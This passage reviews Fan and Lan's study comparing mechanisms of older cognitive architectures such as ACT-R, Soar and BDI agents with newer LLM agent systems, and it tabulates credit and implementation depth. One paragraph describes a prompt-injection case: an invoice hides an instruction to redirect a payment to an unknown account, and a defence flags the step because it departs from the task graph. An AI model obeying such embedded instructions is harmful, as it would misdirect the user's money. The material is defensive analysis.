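Fan and Lan compare mechanisms one at a time, which avoids broad verdicts such as "not used". Their older group has ten designs, including the BDI agent and Hearsay-II, a 1970s speech-recognition system whose modules worked together on a shared "blackboard". Most of the others, such as ACT-R and Soar, are cognitive architectures, which are programs meant to model or reproduce the general workings of a mind. The newer group has eight toolkits for running LLM agents and 42 systems or studies that each focus on one mechanism, such as memory or recovery from errors. Fan and Lan closed the collection on 26 July 2026.

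For each match, they record what information the mechanism uses, what triggers it, and what it then does. One code gives its relation to the older design:

- E1: the newer source credits the older design for the mechanism.
- E2: the newer system has a corresponding structure but does not give that credit.
- E3: the newer system solves the same problem in a substantially different way.
- E4: the parts have a similar arrangement, with no evidence that the idea was passed on.

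A second code, from D0 to D4, records how fully the newer system implements the mechanism. At D0, the system has only a similar idea or label, and at D1 it has a similar function that a program can call. An agent that stores its goal as an explicit record is at D2. It reaches D3 if straying from the goal triggers an intervention, and D4 if the agent uses experience to adjust when it intervenes. Counting the rows in their most detailed table gives these totals.

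| Relation to the older design | D2 | D3 | D4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, credited | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E2, corresponding structure | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| E3, same problem, different solution | 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| E4, similar arrangement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 9 | 19 |

The newer system has a working rule in 18 of the 19 matches, but it credits the older design in only one of those 18. Most of the matches are too loose to show that the newer system borrowed its rule without acknowledgment.

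Memory is a good example. In ACT-R, how easily a fact is recalled depends on how often and how recently it has been used. Each earlier use adds 1/√*t* to a total, where *t* is the time since that use. A fact used twice, one hour ago and four hours ago, has a total of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, while a fact used once, nine hours ago, has a total of 1/3. Retrieval time is inversely proportional to the total, so recalling the second fact takes 4.5 times as long.

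Memory-R1, one of the newer systems, instead trains a language model by trial and error to add, update or delete entries in a store. Memory-R1 and ACT-R both manage what information stays available, but they share no formula, and Fan and Lan code the match E3. Fan and Lan also list the lack of a link between activation and retrieval time as a gap. ACT-R includes this delay because people show it, but an engineer may have no reason to make a computer recall old facts more slowly.

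Some of the newer systems also credit an older source outside the ten designs. AgentHER, which learns from failed attempts, takes its name from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning method. Fan and Lan match AgentHER with Soar. AgentRM, which allocates computing resources among agents, names operating systems as its inspiration in its title, and Fan and Lan match it with EPIC, a model of human performance. KnowNo, which makes a robot ask for help when it is unsure, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method older than LLMs.

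The clearest case is Global Workspace Agents. Its paper names global workspace theory in the title, and Fan and Lan match it with LIDA, an older design that models the same theory, but they still code the match E2. Their single E1 therefore understates how often designers of LLM agents acknowledge older ideas in general. Their review also mentions three other projects that openly connect LLMs to cognitive architectures, but these are not among the 19 rows.

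The totals also depend on how Fan and Lan divided the material. Five of the 19 rows concern one older design, ICARUS, and all five are E3. The proportion of working rules is high partly because they kept a newer case only if its text described such a mechanism in enough detail. They state that their depth codes are the highest they found and do not show how common a mechanism is.

The codes are provisional as well. One person assigned them, and the independent second coding that Fan and Lan planned had not taken place. Two inconsistencies in their examples show why it is needed. The hybrid of a BDI agent and an LLM illustrates E2 in the table that explains the codes, but it is the only E1 in the results. If the table is right, none of the 19 matches has documented credit. They also use the match between EPIC and AIOS, an operating system for LLM agents, to illustrate E4 but code it E3.

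Fan and Lan write in their abstract that modern agents often arrived at these mechanisms "through independent convergence rather than documented inheritance". The evidence fits the lack of documented inheritance better than it fits independent convergence because, as they concede in an appendix, failing to find a stated lineage cannot prove that there was no influence. Interviews with designers, early drafts or code comments would be better evidence of whether there was any.

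Claims that something is absent are just as easy to overturn. Fan and Lan first identified six combinations of mechanisms that no newer system seemed to have. They withdrew one of the six after finding GraSP, which chooses among stored skills according to its confidence, checks each step, repairs failures within limits, and makes a new plan if the repairs fail. Because a single paper overturned a claim based on a deliberate search, there is reason for caution about the Dignums' crosses, which are not based on a search.

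### How LLM agents keep a commitment

Three of the 19 rows are about BDI agents. They have three different relation codes, although all three reach D3.

| Newer system | Relation | What it shares with BDI agents | What it lacks, according to Fan and Lan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hybrids of a BDI agent and an LLM | E1 | Explicit beliefs, goals and plans that control the agent | Rules for reconsidering a goal that carry over to other tasks |
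| Cognitive Control Architecture | E2 | A graph of intended steps that constrains later actions | General rules for suspending, delegating or abandoning a goal |
| Devil's Advocate | E3 | Revising a plan when reflection shows a problem | A lasting record of the intention |

Cognitive Control Architecture is the closest to safety research, because it is meant to keep an agent on its task when an attacker tries to divert it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the money to another account. The system has a graph of the steps the task should involve. A transfer to an unknown account departs from the graph, which triggers a closer check that can lead the system to intervene. Like an intention in a BDI agent, the graph rules out actions that conflict with it.

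A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent that plans to pay a supplier should drop the payment if the supplier cancels the order first. A supervisor that checks only for departures from the plan would let the payment through, because paying the supplier is part of the plan. Comparing the supervisor with the BDI model shows that it lacks a rule for dropping the payment when the order is cancelled, which a missing citation to Rao and Georgeff could not have shown.

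Devil's Advocate prompts the model to anticipate what might go wrong before acting, compare the result with the plan afterwards, and backtrack if necessary. The agent can therefore change course, but it has no separate, fixed record of the original goal. After several revisions, it could be carrying out a sensible plan for a slightly different task.

One recent study of LLM agents measures "goal drift", in which an agent moves away from its assigned goal over a long task, and another diagnoses "premature commitment", in which it settles too early on a wrong approach. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied the trade-off between keeping to a plan and reconsidering it, by comparing simulated belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents that reconsidered their intentions at different rates. "Bold" agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering, did better when the world changed slowly,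 while "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every step, did better when it changed quickly.

Kinny and Georgeff's result could improve present-day tests. If the environment never changes in a benchmark for goal drift, the agent least willing to abandon its goal will score best. Designers could vary how often events make the goal pointless, and record both how often agents abandon a valid goal and how often they pursue a pointless one. They could arrive at this design independently, though reading Kinny and Georgeff's paper would be quicker.

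Fan and Lan propose an experiment to test whether the missing rules matter. One version of an agent would keep a record of its goal, its reasons, and the conditions for reconsidering, and a separate program would decide whether to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon the goal. A second version would use the best existing method, with the same language model, tools and budget. They would reject the older idea if the agent held on to outdated commitments, or if its changes of method did not help. Nobody has run the experiment, so it is unknown whether these rules would make LLM agents safer or would only slow them down.

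The two hybrids in the first row are the clearest cases of acknowledged use. Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman built a conversational agent to train people who answer a child helpline, in which a rule-based BDI program controls the components that use an LLM. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson designed a BDI agent that uses an LLM for reasoning but keeps its beliefs, goals and plans explicit. Each system contains an actual BDI program, so Abou Ali and Dornaika's objection to describing LLM agents in BDI terms does not apply, and engineers could in principle check that program with existing methods for verifying BDI agents.

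Someone who surveys only machine learning and security conferences would miss both papers. The paper on the helpline agent appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Intelligent Virtual Agents, which is about simulated characters, and the other is a 2026 technical report from the University of Utah.
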